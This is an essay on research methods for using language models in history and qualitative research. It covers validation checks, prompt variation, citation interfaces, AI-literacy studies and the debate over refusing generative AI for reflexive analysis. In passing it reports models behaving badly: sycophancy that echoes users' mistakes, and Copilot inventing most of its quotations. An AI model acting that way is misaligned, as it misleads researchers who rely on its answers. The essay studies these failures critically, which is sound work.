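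Some errors are easy to notice, since a bad transcription produces odd words and a wrong date may conflict with a postmark. But if a model mislabels whether a letter expresses doubt, the error goes unnoticed until somebody reads the letter independently. A scholar needs to check less when the model has a better record, but no record can replace the scholar's own reading when that reading is what the article offers.

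| What the historian takes from the model | Record on this task | How a failure would show | Purpose | Who can answer for it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriptions of the letters | Good on sample pages in similar handwriting | Odd words, and comparison with the scans | To have a text to read | The historian, using the scans | Reliance |
| A list of letters worth reading | Unknown | Reading exposes poor suggestions, though not omissions | To decide where to start | The historian, after reading them | Reliance |
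| A fall in doubt from 31% to 19%, unchecked | Unknown | It probably wouldn't | To support the main claim | Nobody | Outsourcing |
| The same comparison, corrected with blind expert labels | Measured on a random sample | The experts' labels would differ | To support the main claim | The historian, for the percentages | Reliance |
| The meaning of the diffident young naturalist's letter | No agreed answers to test against | Only another reader's objection | To understand the letter | Only somebody who has read it | Outsourcing, unless the historian reads it too |

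The corrected percentages are the hardest case. A historian could get them by hiring experts to label the sample, without reading any letters, and could still justifiably report how often naturalists expressed doubt. The test allows this because the claim is about frequency and the experts have the evidence for it. Most historians would then want to explain the change, perhaps by arguing that naturalists grew more confident as science became a profession. The percentages fit that explanation, but they would also fit others, and the historian would have to read the letters to choose between them.

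## Working practices that keep judgement with the scholar

A historian can use a chart showing a decline in doubt among naturalists to decide which letters to read next, or cite it in an article as evidence that naturalists grew more confident. Simons and colleagues call these uses exploratory and justificatory, and how much checking they ask for depends mostly on which one the scholar intends. If the chart is wrong, a historian who is exploring will usually find out by reading the letters and lose an afternoon, but one who cites it as evidence publishes the mistake as a finding.

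They sum up their programme in four lessons: choosing a model involves interpretive as well as technical trade-offs; interpretive research with models requires literacy; the disciplines should make their own datasets, tasks and tests; and models should add to established methods, not replace them. The lessons come from a survey of methods, and there seems to be no study comparing scholars who follow them with scholars who don't, but researchers have tested some of the individual practices, with mixed results.

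### Exploratory and justificatory use

In exploratory use, a model's output is a proposal, such as a possible reading, a pattern to investigate or an objection to the scholar's argument. The pace of the work then depends on how fast the scholar can read. A model can suggest 500 letters in a minute, but a historian who spends five minutes on each needs about 42 hours to read them. Simons and colleagues therefore expect exploratory use to do more to widen the range of interpretations a scholar can try than to speed up the work.

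Justificatory use has stricter conditions. The model needs a clearly specified task and has to give structured answers that somebody can check. The researcher must first test it on that task and that kind of material, and ideally compare the results with other evidence. If the procedure passes, the researcher can use it on a much larger collection, knowing roughly how often it goes wrong.

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, used a model in this way to score school students' answers to science problems as incorrect, partly correct or correct. People first rated a random tenth of the answers independently, and the researchers let GPT-4o score the rest only after it had met reliability criteria they had set in advance. Adding its scores to the human ones barely changed the level of agreement. This is good practice, but the study compared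 two groups of students, and overall agreement can't show whether the model scored one group more generously than the other.

The two uses are hard to keep apart. Suppose the historian explores the letters with a chatbot, notices that doubt seems to decline, and then carefully tests for the decline on the same letters. The test will probably succeed, because those letters suggested the idea. To guard against this, the historian can set aside some letters at the start, for example by exploring only 2,000 and testing any resulting claim on the other 8,000. This works for claims about frequency but does little for an interpretation of a single letter, where an idea from a model may stay in the historian's mind whatever later checks show.

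### Why each component needs its own check

Simons and colleagues recommend judging each component of a pipeline by what it contributes to the argument. In their example, a system finds passages and then writes a reply based on them. The reply may be exploratory, something to argue with, but the search is part of the justification because it determines which passages count as evidence. A historian who discards the reply and quotes only from the letters the system found still depends on the search.

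The parts of the pipeline need different standards. Applying the strict standard everywhere would mean validating a list of suggestions that the historian will read anyway, while applying the loose one everywhere would make the article's claims depend on an untested search. Testing only the final percentage could also miss errors, because the search might drop doubtful letters while the labelling step finds too much doubt, and the two errors can cancel out.

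To check the search, the historian needs to read some of the letters it left out. If it returned 2,000 of the 10,000 letters, the historian could read 200 chosen at random from the other 8,000. If six of those made a tentative scientific claim, that would suggest the search missed about 240 such letters in all (6/200 × 8,000). If five of the six came from the early half of the collection, the search might be leaving out tentative claims mainly from that half, but six letters are too few to be sure, so the historian would need to read more.

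Testing each component separately can miss failures in how they work together. Even when a letter is split and labelled correctly, the young naturalist's apology can be separated from his claim. Somebody therefore also has to follow a few whole letters from the scan to the final label.

The first lesson, on choosing a model, follows from the same concern, because some models give a critic more to inspect than others. A system that combines search with generation can leave a record that critics can check, but Simons and colleagues point out that this depends on whether the system shows the passages it found and whether researchers save their prompts and note the model's version.

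### Fixing the concept before using the model

These tests mean little unless the historian has decided what the pipeline should measure. Some digital humanities scholars therefore argue for a theory-first approach, in which researchers settle their concepts before writing a prompt, a step that chatbots have made easy to skip.

Scholars first decide what they are using the model to study. A historian who asks a model how Victorian naturalists expressed doubt may be studying the naturalists, or how a model trained on recent text portrays Victorians. Both are legitimate subjects, but the model's answer is evidence about something different in each case. Scholars then choose the unit of study. Doubt could belong to a sentence, a letter or a correspondence lasting ten years, and since a model handles all three easily, only the historian's theory can determine which is appropriate. Finally, they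 define what they are looking for and choose their material accordingly. Four papers at a 2024 conference on computational humanities research measured how readers receive literature, one by literary quality, one by topics, one by individual preference and one by the course of an author's recognition. Each choice can be defended, but results for one don't automatically apply to the others.

A prompt is then a measuring instrument, and it can fail in two ways that psychologists have long known from questionnaires. It can cover too little of the concept. For example, "Does the writer say they are unsure?" misses a naturalist who shows doubt by asking for another specimen. It can also pick up something other than the concept, such as politeness. A historian with a written definition can check for both failures, because the definition specifies what the labels should have included and left out.

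Nobody seems to have tested whether researchers who work theory-first get better results. The indirect evidence is fairly strong, since rival definitions changed more labels than rewording did in Mamaev and colleagues' study. One objection is that interpretive scholars learn what their concepts mean by reading, so a historian who fixes the definition of "doubt" on the first day may not discover that the category was wrong. The approach allows for this by letting scholars revise their theory in light of the results. However, a historian who revises the definition after seeing the chart could, even unintentionally, choose the one that gives the best trend. Dating each version of the definition and publishing the results for the earlier ones would let readers judge whether this had happened.

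### Varying prompts and models

Once the definition is fixed, the historian can change everything else to see whether the finding holds. Simons and colleagues recommend stress-testing outputs by changing prompts. To do this systematically, the historian might vary whether the prompt describes the model as an expert, whether the instructions come before or after the letter, and whether the question is formal or colloquial. With two options for each, there are eight possible prompts. If doubt falls by between five and nine points under all eight, the decline doesn't depend on one particular wording. If three of the eight show no decline, the historian should report that.

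A scholar who runs all eight prompts and keeps only the one that agrees best with the experts is choosing a prompt rather than testing the finding. That prompt can still distort a trend, as it did with the comments on news sites. The eight prompts also have to mean the same thing. Replacing "unsure" with "hesitant" may change the definition, in which case a different result would not be evidence of instability.

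Repeating an analysis with different prompts and models reveals findings that depend on an arbitrary choice. It can't reveal a mistake they all share, such as the common drift in the models' estimates of past temperatures. Agreement between three models about a letter from 1831 is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three historians who read it separately.

### Test sets that keep disagreement

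General benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, mostly have stable categories and one right answer per question. Simons and colleagues warn that scholars who use these benchmarks may also adopt the assumptions behind them, and cite work by Eriksson and colleagues on how benchmarks steer developers towards whatever is easiest to score. They want historians, philosophers and sociologists of science to build varied test sets from well-documented sources, each with a statement of where a method should and shouldn't work. The sets could allow several labels for a passage, record how confident each reader was, or keep disagreements in a structured form. Experts would also read the failures as well as count them.

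How to score a model on such a set depends on what the historian wants from it. Suppose ten historians read each of 100 letters like the young naturalist's, and each time six call the letter polite and four call it doubtful. A model that always answers "no doubt" would score perfectly both on matching the majority and on giving an answer that at least one historian accepts. Only comparing how often the model and the historians report doubt (0% and 40%) would show that the model leaves out a defensible reading.

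A historian who wants suggestions from a model only needs each answer to be plausible, but one who wants to report how contested the letters are has to compare the whole spread of the model's answers with that of historians' answers. Even if they matched, that wouldn't prove the model had found the historians' reasons. Ten historians from one department may also represent only one way of reading.

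Scholars have already made a few test sets, including the "Planck" labels and Chronologic's questions about the past. These show that disciplines can make their own tests, but the historian would learn little about doubt from either. Building a set for every concept would be far too much work for individuals, which is presumably why Simons and colleagues call for shared standards and partnerships with computer scientists.

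### Logs and links that nobody opens

Simons and colleagues ask researchers to report their tools, datasets, versions, prompts and preprocessing so that readers can trace a published claim back to its sources. Logs help a colleague who gets a different result find out why, and links from claims to passages let the colleague read the original text and argue about what it means.

Both depend on someone checking, and people mostly don't. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in its answers. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. For some, the citations were relevant to the answer, and for others the researchers had taken them at random from earlier participants' questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, although relevant ones raised it more. Participants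 checked citations for only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any, and hovering over a citation to see its address apparently counted as a check.

People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Checking may have exposed problems, or doubtful people may just check more, since the researchers couldn't assign who checked. The participants earned two dollars and had no article to defend, so scholars would surely check more often. Still, the result complicates Kim and colleagues' finding that sources reduce reliance on wrong answers. A link protects readers who open it, but may just make the answer look better supported to those who don't.

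Long logs have the same problem. Eight prompts on 10,000 letters produce 80,000 answers, which no reviewer will read. A more useful archive would also contain fifty letters chosen at random, which a reviewer could get through in an afternoon. Each would come with its scan, transcription and label, and a sentence from the historian on whether the label is right.

### PaperTrail

When an answer cites a passage, readers must still work out which part of the answer the passage supports and what the answer omitted. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that does some of this work. A model splits each source paper into separate claims, and software looks for the sentences that support them. When a user asks a question, one model writes the answer and another step divides it into claims. The system then uses SPECTER, a model trained on citations, to shortlist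 the papers' claims that are relevant to the question, and a language model pairs them with the claims in the answer.

Teal cards show paired claims, red cards show relevant claims the answer left out, and a bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers. The red cards are the best idea in the design, because checking an answer against its own citations won't reveal what it omits. For the letters, the red cards might show that an essay on growing confidence had ignored several late letters full of hesitation. They couldn't show what the letters themselves leave out. Letters are also less tidy than scientific papers, which usually state a claim and then support it.

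PaperTrail also makes errors. On biomedical abstracts in which people had marked the claims, it recovered 88% of the marked claims, and 63% of the claims it extracted matched a marked one. The second figure is low partly because the annotators marked whole sentences, which PaperTrail divides further. Google's Gemini extracted and matched the claims and also wrote the texts being checked, so the checks may have missed some errors for the same reason that Gemini made them.

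To test the interface, Martin-Boyle and colleagues recruited scientists and engineers from NASA and analysed the results of 26. Each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one comparing four papers on Mars missions and one defending one of those papers against critics. They used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, an ordinary interface that displayed the source passage when they clicked on a sentence. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

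Reliance = 1 − LD(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|)

Here x is the draft, y is the edited text, |x| and |y| are their lengths in words, and LD is the smallest number of words someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one into the other. If an editor replaces 60 words of a 300-word draft, reliance is 1 − 60/300, or 0.8. (The researchers left out common words such as "the".)

| Average | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
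|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Only the falls in trust and usability were statistically significant. Participants became warier of the model but still edited as little as before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a complicated interface used up attention, that its openness may have been reassuring, or that it made some people more trusting and others less. Time pressure clearly contributed. The system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, participants had been told to aim for 20 minutes per draft, and more than half complained about time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint."

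The study is weaker evidence against PaperTrail than it looks. Someone who verifies a sentence and rightly leaves it alone gets the same reliance score as someone who never read it, and nobody assessed whether the edited texts were more accurate. With 26 people, a moderate change in editing could also go undetected. On the other hand, the study excluded 12 people who had finished it, some of them because delays had kept them from engaging with the system, and real users would face delays too. Most importantly for scholars, these researchers became more sceptical but didn't edit the text more, at least when they were in a hurry and the text wasn't their own.

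### Does literacy change what people do?

Literacy, in Simons and colleagues' sense, includes both technical understanding and source criticism, a skill historians already have. It doesn't require every historian to become a programmer. A historian reading a chatbot's essay should ask which system wrote it, which letters the system had access to, which categories it imposed, which ambiguities it removed and which alternatives it excluded.

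*Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) develops a similar idea from hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation. It treats a model's outputs as candidate readings, and uses "interpretive misplacement" for the mistake of accepting one as the settled meaning without a stated frame, defensible alternatives or passages that readers can find. A historian could ask the model for all three, for example by specifying naturalists writing before 1850 and the narrow definition of doubt, and requiring at least two readings of each letter with the words that support them. This would help prevent ambiguity collapse, but Razeghi's argument is conceptual and the paper does not test it. A model may also supply a weak second reading just because the prompt required one.

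The evidence on training is mixed. Clerc and colleagues gave French students aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how models work and fail, and two days later compared them with students who hadn't attended. Both groups solved science problems with a chatbot and received suggested prompts, half of which lacked important information. Workshop students accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, while the other group did so 27.9% of the time. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got modestly better final scores.

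The researchers had to assign whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, and two days is a short time. A follow-up question to the same chatbot is also a limited check, and the study didn't cover verification against outside sources. Still, what students said about their own habits and attitudes didn't reliably predict what they did, so a researcher's assurance of having used a model critically is probably weak evidence without a record of the checks.

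Training people to evaluate a model's output doesn't fully protect them from its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, including practice in such evaluation, diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult correct advice from GPT-4o, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The second group scored 14 points lower after statistical adjustment, or about 28 points lower on the three altered cases if the whole loss came from those. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the doctors did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Since all 44 had received the training, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

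AI literacy also only partly protects scholars from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found that users' mistakes reappeared in a model's advice and made both the advice and the users' final work worse. Training in AI literacy and prompting reduced the direct copying of wrong rankings, but didn't stop users' errors from spreading into the conversation. A historian who tells a chatbot that naturalists grew more confident and asks for evidence may likewise get an answer that repeats the assumption and adds quotations to support it. Asking for the best evidence against the assumption is an easy precaution, but it doesn't replace reading the letters.

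*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) reports that students' AI literacy predicted how they relied on models, while motivation was the main predictor of how much. Training therefore shouldn't be expected to make people use models less, but it can reasonably aim to improve how students and scholars use them, since heavy use with good checks is safer than occasional use with none.

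### The practices applied to the letters

The table assumes that the historian wants to publish a percentage and also to explain it.

| Step | Role | Check | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the collection | Justificatory | Compare who wrote to whom in each half of the century | Early letters are from juniors to eminent men, and late ones are between colleagues |
| Transcribing | Justificatory | Compare random pages with the scans | The software drops crossed-out words |
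| Splitting into passages | Justificatory | Read random passages within their letters | An apology is separated from its claim |
| Searching for scientific claims | Justificatory | Read random letters that the search left out | Tentative claims never reach the model |
| Defining doubt | The historian's decision | Write the definition first, and keep a rival one | The model counts politeness as doubt |
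| Labelling | Justificatory | Have experts label a random sample from each half before seeing the model's labels, then correct the result statistically | Errors vary with the date |
| Choosing a prompt and model | Justificatory | Repeat with eight prompts and a second model | The decline depends on one wording |
| Suggesting why doubt declined | Exploratory | Ask for rival explanations, then read letters that bear on each | The model offers a stock story about professionalisation |
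| Quoting a letter | Justificatory | Open the scan and read the whole letter | The quotation is invented, or means something else in context |
| Publishing | Record | Ask a colleague to trace ten claims to their sources | Links are broken or versions are missing |

Chatbots appear openly in only one row, the explanation of the decline, where the historian's reading provides all the justification. Most of the other rows concern steps that a reader of the finished chart wouldn't know had happened.

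### What the checks cost

Blind expert labels on a random sample have the strongest support, because the mathematics shows why they work and researchers have tried them on many datasets. Studies of annotation also support varying prompts and models to expose fragile findings. Literacy training and source links have some experimental support and some clear failures, while claim-level evidence has so far changed opinions more than behaviour. Good arguments and examples support source criticism of outputs, theory-first work, complete logs and test sets that preserve disagreement, but there have been hardly any trials of these practices. None of the experiments on users involved historians working on their own sources.

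The better-supported checks are also slow. At five minutes a letter, two experts who each label the same 200 letters need about 33 hours in total. Reading 200 letters that the search left out takes another 17 hours, and comparing 50 transcribed pages with their scans takes about eight, at ten minutes a page. Together the checks take 58 hours, compared with 833 hours to read all 10,000 letters. The checked pipeline still saves most of the reading time, but it is much slower than asking a chatbot for an essay, which takes a minute.

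A small collection is quicker to read in full. Reading 300 letters takes 25 hours, less than half the time the checks take, and the break-even point on these assumptions is about 700 letters. Below that, a historian who wants percentages should probably read everything and use a model only for suggestions, if at all.

When a deadline approaches, researchers first drop the checks that take this much time, as the NASA researchers found with 20 minutes per draft. It therefore helps to schedule the checks so that the work can't continue until they are done. If the experts label their sample before the historian runs the model, nobody can later skip the labelling because the chart already looks convincing. This is harder in the short sessions of Berry's AI sprints, unless the team prepares the sample in advance. Some projects won't have the money or the experts for any of these checks. Simons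 and colleagues say that researchers should restrict how they use a model, or refuse to use it, when they can't meet the basic conditions of research integrity.

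## The dispute over refusing generative AI in qualitative research

Some qualitative researchers refuse to use generative AI for analysis even when they have the resources to run every check. In 2025, 419 of them stated this position in an open letter. Checks such as blind expert labels measure how often a model is wrong, but the signatories defend a way of working in which labels aren't right or wrong in that sense. Their critics reply that researchers can use a model and still do the interpreting themselves.

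### Reflexive thematic analysis

In thematic analysis, researchers label extracts and develop themes. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke (2024), in *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis*, sort its many versions into three groups. In coding-reliability versions, researchers use structured procedures to show that their coding is accurate, typically by having several people apply the same codebook and measuring how well they agree. Codebook versions are also fairly structured but put less weight on accuracy. In the reflexive version, which Braun and Clarke first described in 2006, researchers let their codes change as they get to know the material and keep asking how their own assumptions shape what they see.

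In a study of professionals who cared for dying people during the Covid-19 pandemic, the first author read each transcript several times, wrote down reflections on it, coded it by hand and used mind maps to build themes from the codes. *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine* (Braun and Clarke, 2024) singles out the study's account of this process as a good one.

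Reflexive researchers treat their own position as a resource, whereas researchers who want accurate coding treat it as a source of bias. Suppose two historians analyse the naturalists' letters reflexively. One grew up in a family where people apologised before every disagreement, and recognises "with great diffidence" as a move in an argument. The other spent years as the most junior person in a department, and notices how much the young naturalist stands to lose. They may develop different themes, and both sets may be good. Measuring their agreement would be pointless, because Braun and Clarke don't think the meaning was already in the letters for both to find. In a 2023 editorial, quoted in Glessmer's *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)* (2026), they "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate". Either historian could still make mistakes, such as misquoting a letter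 or ignoring letters that don't fit their themes.

Braun and Clarke also distinguish themes from topics. "Experiences of caring for a sick child" is a topic, and a researcher could write it down before reading any interviews. "Living with the shadow", from a study of parents whose children had life-limiting conditions, is a theme because it expresses an idea that recurs in what different parents said. In the letters, "expressions of doubt" is a topic, while "apology as the price of being heard" might be a theme. Researchers develop such themes through the work of coding. If a model does the coding, the researcher has skipped the work that was supposed to produce the interpretation, even if the model's labels look sensible.

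### The open letter

Braun and Clarke wrote the letter with Tanisha Jowsey, Deborah Lupton and Michelle Fine. It appeared in *Qualitative Inquiry* as Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025), *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*. The abstract lists 419 signatories from 32 countries, as does *Drowning in the Tech Tsunami?* (2025), Bond University's notice of a webinar by Jowsey. The figure of 38 countries comes from a Times Higher Education opinion piece, Goh (2026), *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, and is probably a mistake.

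The letter makes three arguments against generative AI: it only simulates intelligence and cannot make meaning; qualitative research should "remain a distinctly human practice"; and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content for it. The letter describes the third argument as more ethical than methodological but connected to the other two, in a passage quoted by Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*. They are presumably connected because a harm is harder to excuse when the tool can't do the analysis. The letter concludes that generative AI is inappropriate in every phase of reflexive analysis, including initial coding.

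The scope of the rejection is a little unclear. The title and abstract limit it to reflexive approaches, but the second ground concerns qualitative research in general. Some critics answer the broader claim, which is easier to attack. The narrower reading is better, because the abstract bases the case on whether AI fits approaches that require "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher".

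The second ground doesn't depend on the first. If a future model really did understand the young naturalist's letter, it would be another interpreter with a position of its own, and an article presented as the historian's reading would still require the historian to interpret the letter. This independence helps the signatories' case, because there is no agreed test for whether a machine makes meaning.

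### Two tests on the same interviews

Jowsey had also tested a model, Microsoft's Copilot, with Stapleton and other colleagues (*Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, 2025). In September 2024, they gave it five sets of health research data and asked it, in a single prompt, to carry out a whole thematic analysis and report four to eight themes, with quotations, in 800 words. Copilot took one to about two minutes and drew most of its material from the first two or three pages. On average, 57.5% of its quotations did not exist in the data.

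The human researchers who had published on the same data did better, but 14.8% of their quotations were also untraceable. That figure is probably too high, because one team had released only 15 of its 54 interviews. (The article's text elsewhere gives 44.5% for Copilot and 20.5% for the humans, but these are the standard deviations.)

In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, De Paoli (2025) blames the design of the test. De Paoli used GPT-4o to reanalyse one of the five datasets, interviews about parents with traits of borderline personality disorder. The model coded one interview at a time, compared the codes in pairs to merge duplicates, and then grouped them into themes. It produced six themes for the professionals who work with these parents, whereas Copilot had found none. Copilot had also invented seven of its eight quotations. De Paoli checked 21 of GPT-4o's quotations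 and traced all of them to the interviews, although the model had shortened four. With a sample this small, the true share of invented quotations could be as high as 13%, but that is far below Copilot's share.

De Paoli wants critics to argue from evidence like this instead of from what machines are in principle. De Paoli takes this approach from Alan Turing, who replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test of how a machine behaves, and would likewise ask whether a person and a model working together can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. On this view, the letter's first reason for refusal is a philosophical assumption that no result could overturn.

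For coding-reliability and codebook research, this is the right approach, and De Paoli shows that Jowsey and Stapleton's team did not test Copilot fairly. But neither test provides much evidence about reflexive analysis. The researchers who first analysed De Paoli's dataset used two coders and a shared framework, which is closer to a codebook method. De Paoli's themes include "Support Systems and Community" and "Coping Mechanisms and Strategies", which Braun and Clarke would call topics. The standard of "close enough to a human analyst" is also hard to apply when two good analysts are expected to differ. Researchers could ask blind judges which of several analyses is most illuminating, and a model's might well win. That would be evidence of the quality of the analysis, but not of whether the named author had done the interpreting.

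Jowsey and Stapleton's team had concluded that careful prompting might make Copilot useful for supporting thematic analysis. This conclusion is compatible with the letter because the team had already argued that researchers should not delegate many values-based approaches to AI.

### Critical use under the researcher's control

The letter's other critics mostly accept that a model should not do the interpreting. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, defend "critical engagement", in which a model supports the analysis while the researcher keeps close control. They compare the model with the software that qualitative researchers already use to organise their coding, and warn that outright rejection would cut the field off from wider changes in how people produce knowledge. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the older software mainly stores and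 retrieves codes that the researcher invented, while a language model proposes its own.

Nguyen-Trung and Friese develop the idea in a separate article that Glessmer summarises. They agree with the signatories that automated coding only looks like analysis. In their view, people code because they can't hold a whole dataset in memory, and a model doesn't need that aid. So they would drop line-by-line coding. The researcher would instead ask the model for summaries, quotations and contrasting views from the data, then work out what these mean. They add that reflexivity never required working alone, since researchers have always thought with the help of books, diagrams and colleagues.

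This last point is a good argument against the claim that AI is inappropriate in every phase. The account of coding is the weak point, because coding does more than make up for poor memory. It also forces the researcher to look at every passage, including the dull ones. Friese has also described how themes from weeks of coding reappeared "within minutes" in conversation with a model. Causal Map's *GenAI is distracted by shiny things* (2025) objects that this repeats a mistake Braun and Clarke have long criticised, writing as though themes simply emerge from a text. Glessmer likes the idea of asking a model to find a half-remembered quotation but is much more wary of its summaries, because people under time pressure will accept a plausible one.

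Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the signatories' concerns about meaning, bias and the environment but doesn't think they justify rejecting every use. Greenhalgh would ask who holds epistemic authority, meaning who decides what counts as a finding, and would separate analysis led by AI from analysis led by people. The question is useful because epistemic outsourcing consists of giving a model unwarranted authority. It is also hard to answer, because researchers can believe they are in charge while deferring to the model. The annotators in New York approved every one of their labels and would surely have said that they were in charge, yet their labels ended up close to GPT-4's suggestions.

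Goh, who runs a company that sells AI software for qualitative research, argues that a model can prompt researchers to be reflexive without being reflexive itself. In one study of 371 transcripts of classroom discussions, a model counted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument. The human analysts had dismissed it, and the disagreement made them reconsider what they meant by reasoning. Goh also reports that the model agreed with experts 96% of the time, but a reflexive researcher would consider that irrelevant. The disagreement supports Goh's argument better, but it depended on the analysts having made their own judgement. If they had started from the model's labels, they might not have noticed anything to reconsider.

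Goh mainly accuses the signatories of protecting their identity as people who do slow, careful work by hand. Perhaps some are, but that wouldn't make their argument wrong, just as Goh's commercial interest doesn't make the classroom example wrong.

The letter's authors don't seem to have published an answer to these critics. De Paoli quotes an online post in which Lupton, replying to comments on the letter, asked whether "AI Worship" was "the new Religion". The post doesn't address Greenhalgh's question or Goh's example.

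### Closed models, open models and integrity codes

Other opponents of AI base their case less on what interpretation is. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025) argue that generative AI is not a valid method for qualitative coding "in its current opaque form". Companies don't disclose how they trained their models, and most studies don't report essentials such as the model, its settings or the prompts. Readers therefore can't judge whether the process was consistent or whether the findings rest on the data, two common standards for interpretive research. Researchers also have no shared procedure for checking the output. Couto Teixeira and colleagues doubt that AI saves any time, because researchers must look for passages the model missed as well as labels it got wrong.

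They are probably right about time in most interview studies. By the earlier estimate, a properly checked pipeline saved time only above about 700 letters, and the largest of Jowsey and Stapleton's five datasets came from 54 interviews. Their argument about time fails for a collection of 10,000 letters.

Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer (2026), in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, answer the objection about opacity. They point out that generative AI includes many different models, some of them fully open. Researchers can download Olmo, for example, whose developers have published its training data and every step of its training. These models run on a researcher's own computer, so confidential interviews never leave it. Ibrahim and colleagues would tend to agree with a ban on ChatGPT, but not with a ban on all generative AI. They also think language models suit interpretive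 work, because the models represent each word according to its context and can process a long document as a whole.

Their answer reduces secrecy but only partly reduces opacity, because knowing everything in Olmo's training data doesn't explain why it called the young naturalist doubtful. De Paoli replies that people board aeroplanes without understanding them, but aeroplanes have an excellent record at the task passengers trust them with. Ibrahim and colleagues are more careful, asking researchers to assume that a model is biased, find out what it tends to amplify or suppress, and analyse part of the data themselves for comparison. They call this "technological reflexivity".

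Guest and colleagues' argument in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of ‘AI’ Technologies in Academia* (2025) applies to all academic work. They complain that universities have adopted AI products without asking staff or students, and no longer treat refusal as a legitimate position. According to a critical reply, Replication Index's *Against the “Against* (2025), their framework rests on the five principles of the Dutch code of conduct for research integrity: honesty, scrupulousness, transparency, independence and responsibility. The reply objects that AI, properly used, can speed up learning and sharpen critical thinking.

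A code like this is a good way to judge particular uses. If the historian took percentages from an ordinary chatbot and kept no record, the work would fail on transparency, and if nobody had tested the labels, it would fail on scrupulousness. The same analysis could pass on both if the historian used an open model, tested the labels and reported the work fully. The principle of responsibility would still require the historian to consider the harm involved. So the principles rule out much current practice but not generative AI itself. They also give researchers a professional reason to refuse it, which matters if their employers expect them to use it.

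### Which objections would survive better models

| Objection | Does it apply outside reflexive research? | Would a much better model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Models can't make meaning | Yes, wherever the work is interpretive | Unclear, since better answers wouldn't settle whether the model understands |
| The researcher has to do the interpreting | Only where readers are offered the researcher's own interpretation | No |
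| AI harms workers and the environment | Yes, including uses outside research | No, though smaller models and better working conditions would reduce the harm |
| Nobody can inspect commercial models | Yes | No, but open models partly would |
| Researchers don't report how they used AI | Yes | No, but stricter journals could |
| Checking takes too long | Yes, mainly in small studies | Partly, since somebody still has to establish that the model is better |
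| Models invent quotations | Yes | Mostly, and a simple text search already catches them |

Only the second objection is both specific to interpretation and independent of how good models are, but it doesn't support everything the signatories want. The claim that the researcher must interpret justifies excluding AI from every phase only if using it in one phase spoils the interpretation in the others. The evidence on anchoring suggests that using AI for initial coding does this. There is much less reason to worry about using it at the end of the project to find a quotation the historian remembers or letters that contradict a finished theme.

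*Engaged and Responsible Scholarship* (2025) also argues for refusal on the grounds that a model placed between researchers and the people they study distorts the conditions for sound knowledge. This argument is most convincing for interviews, where someone who has told a researcher about a dying child may expect a person to listen to the recording. The Victorian naturalists have no such expectation, although the historian studying them would still lose whatever direct reading provides.

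Better models could also be a problem for the defenders of AI. Friese and colleagues consider its use legitimate because researchers lead and the model assists. In Causal Map's *What is the Point of Us. A Sci-Fi Story for Researchers* (2025), a signatory of an open letter that Friese organised in reply recounts a friend's objection that researchers may be able to lead today, but the AI won't need them tomorrow. If researchers should lead only because models are not yet good enough, the friend is right. A lasting defence of human control needs something like the letter's second argument, that readers of this kind of research want one person's considered understanding of other people.

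### Does refusal prevent outsourcing?

Sincerely refusing to use a model prevents a researcher from outsourcing to it. People can't stay too close to a suggestion they never saw, and warnings and good intentions have done little to protect those who did see one. A firm rule is also easier to keep when tired than a resolution to be critical. The letter is mostly a personal commitment of this kind, and it invites readers to consider their own position.

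But refusing AI doesn't make research reflexive. Researchers can let a procedure replace their judgement without using a language model, as they did in the 20 papers Braun and Clarke reviewed in *Palliative Medicine*. The papers were published between 2014 and 2022 and cited Braun and Clarke's work. Most did not discuss theory, very few said much about the researchers' own influence, and many presented topics as themes. Some described steps to control bias and make the analysis accurate, which don't belong in reflexive analysis. Just over a third cited standard reporting checklists, which Braun and Clarke think encourage the confusion.

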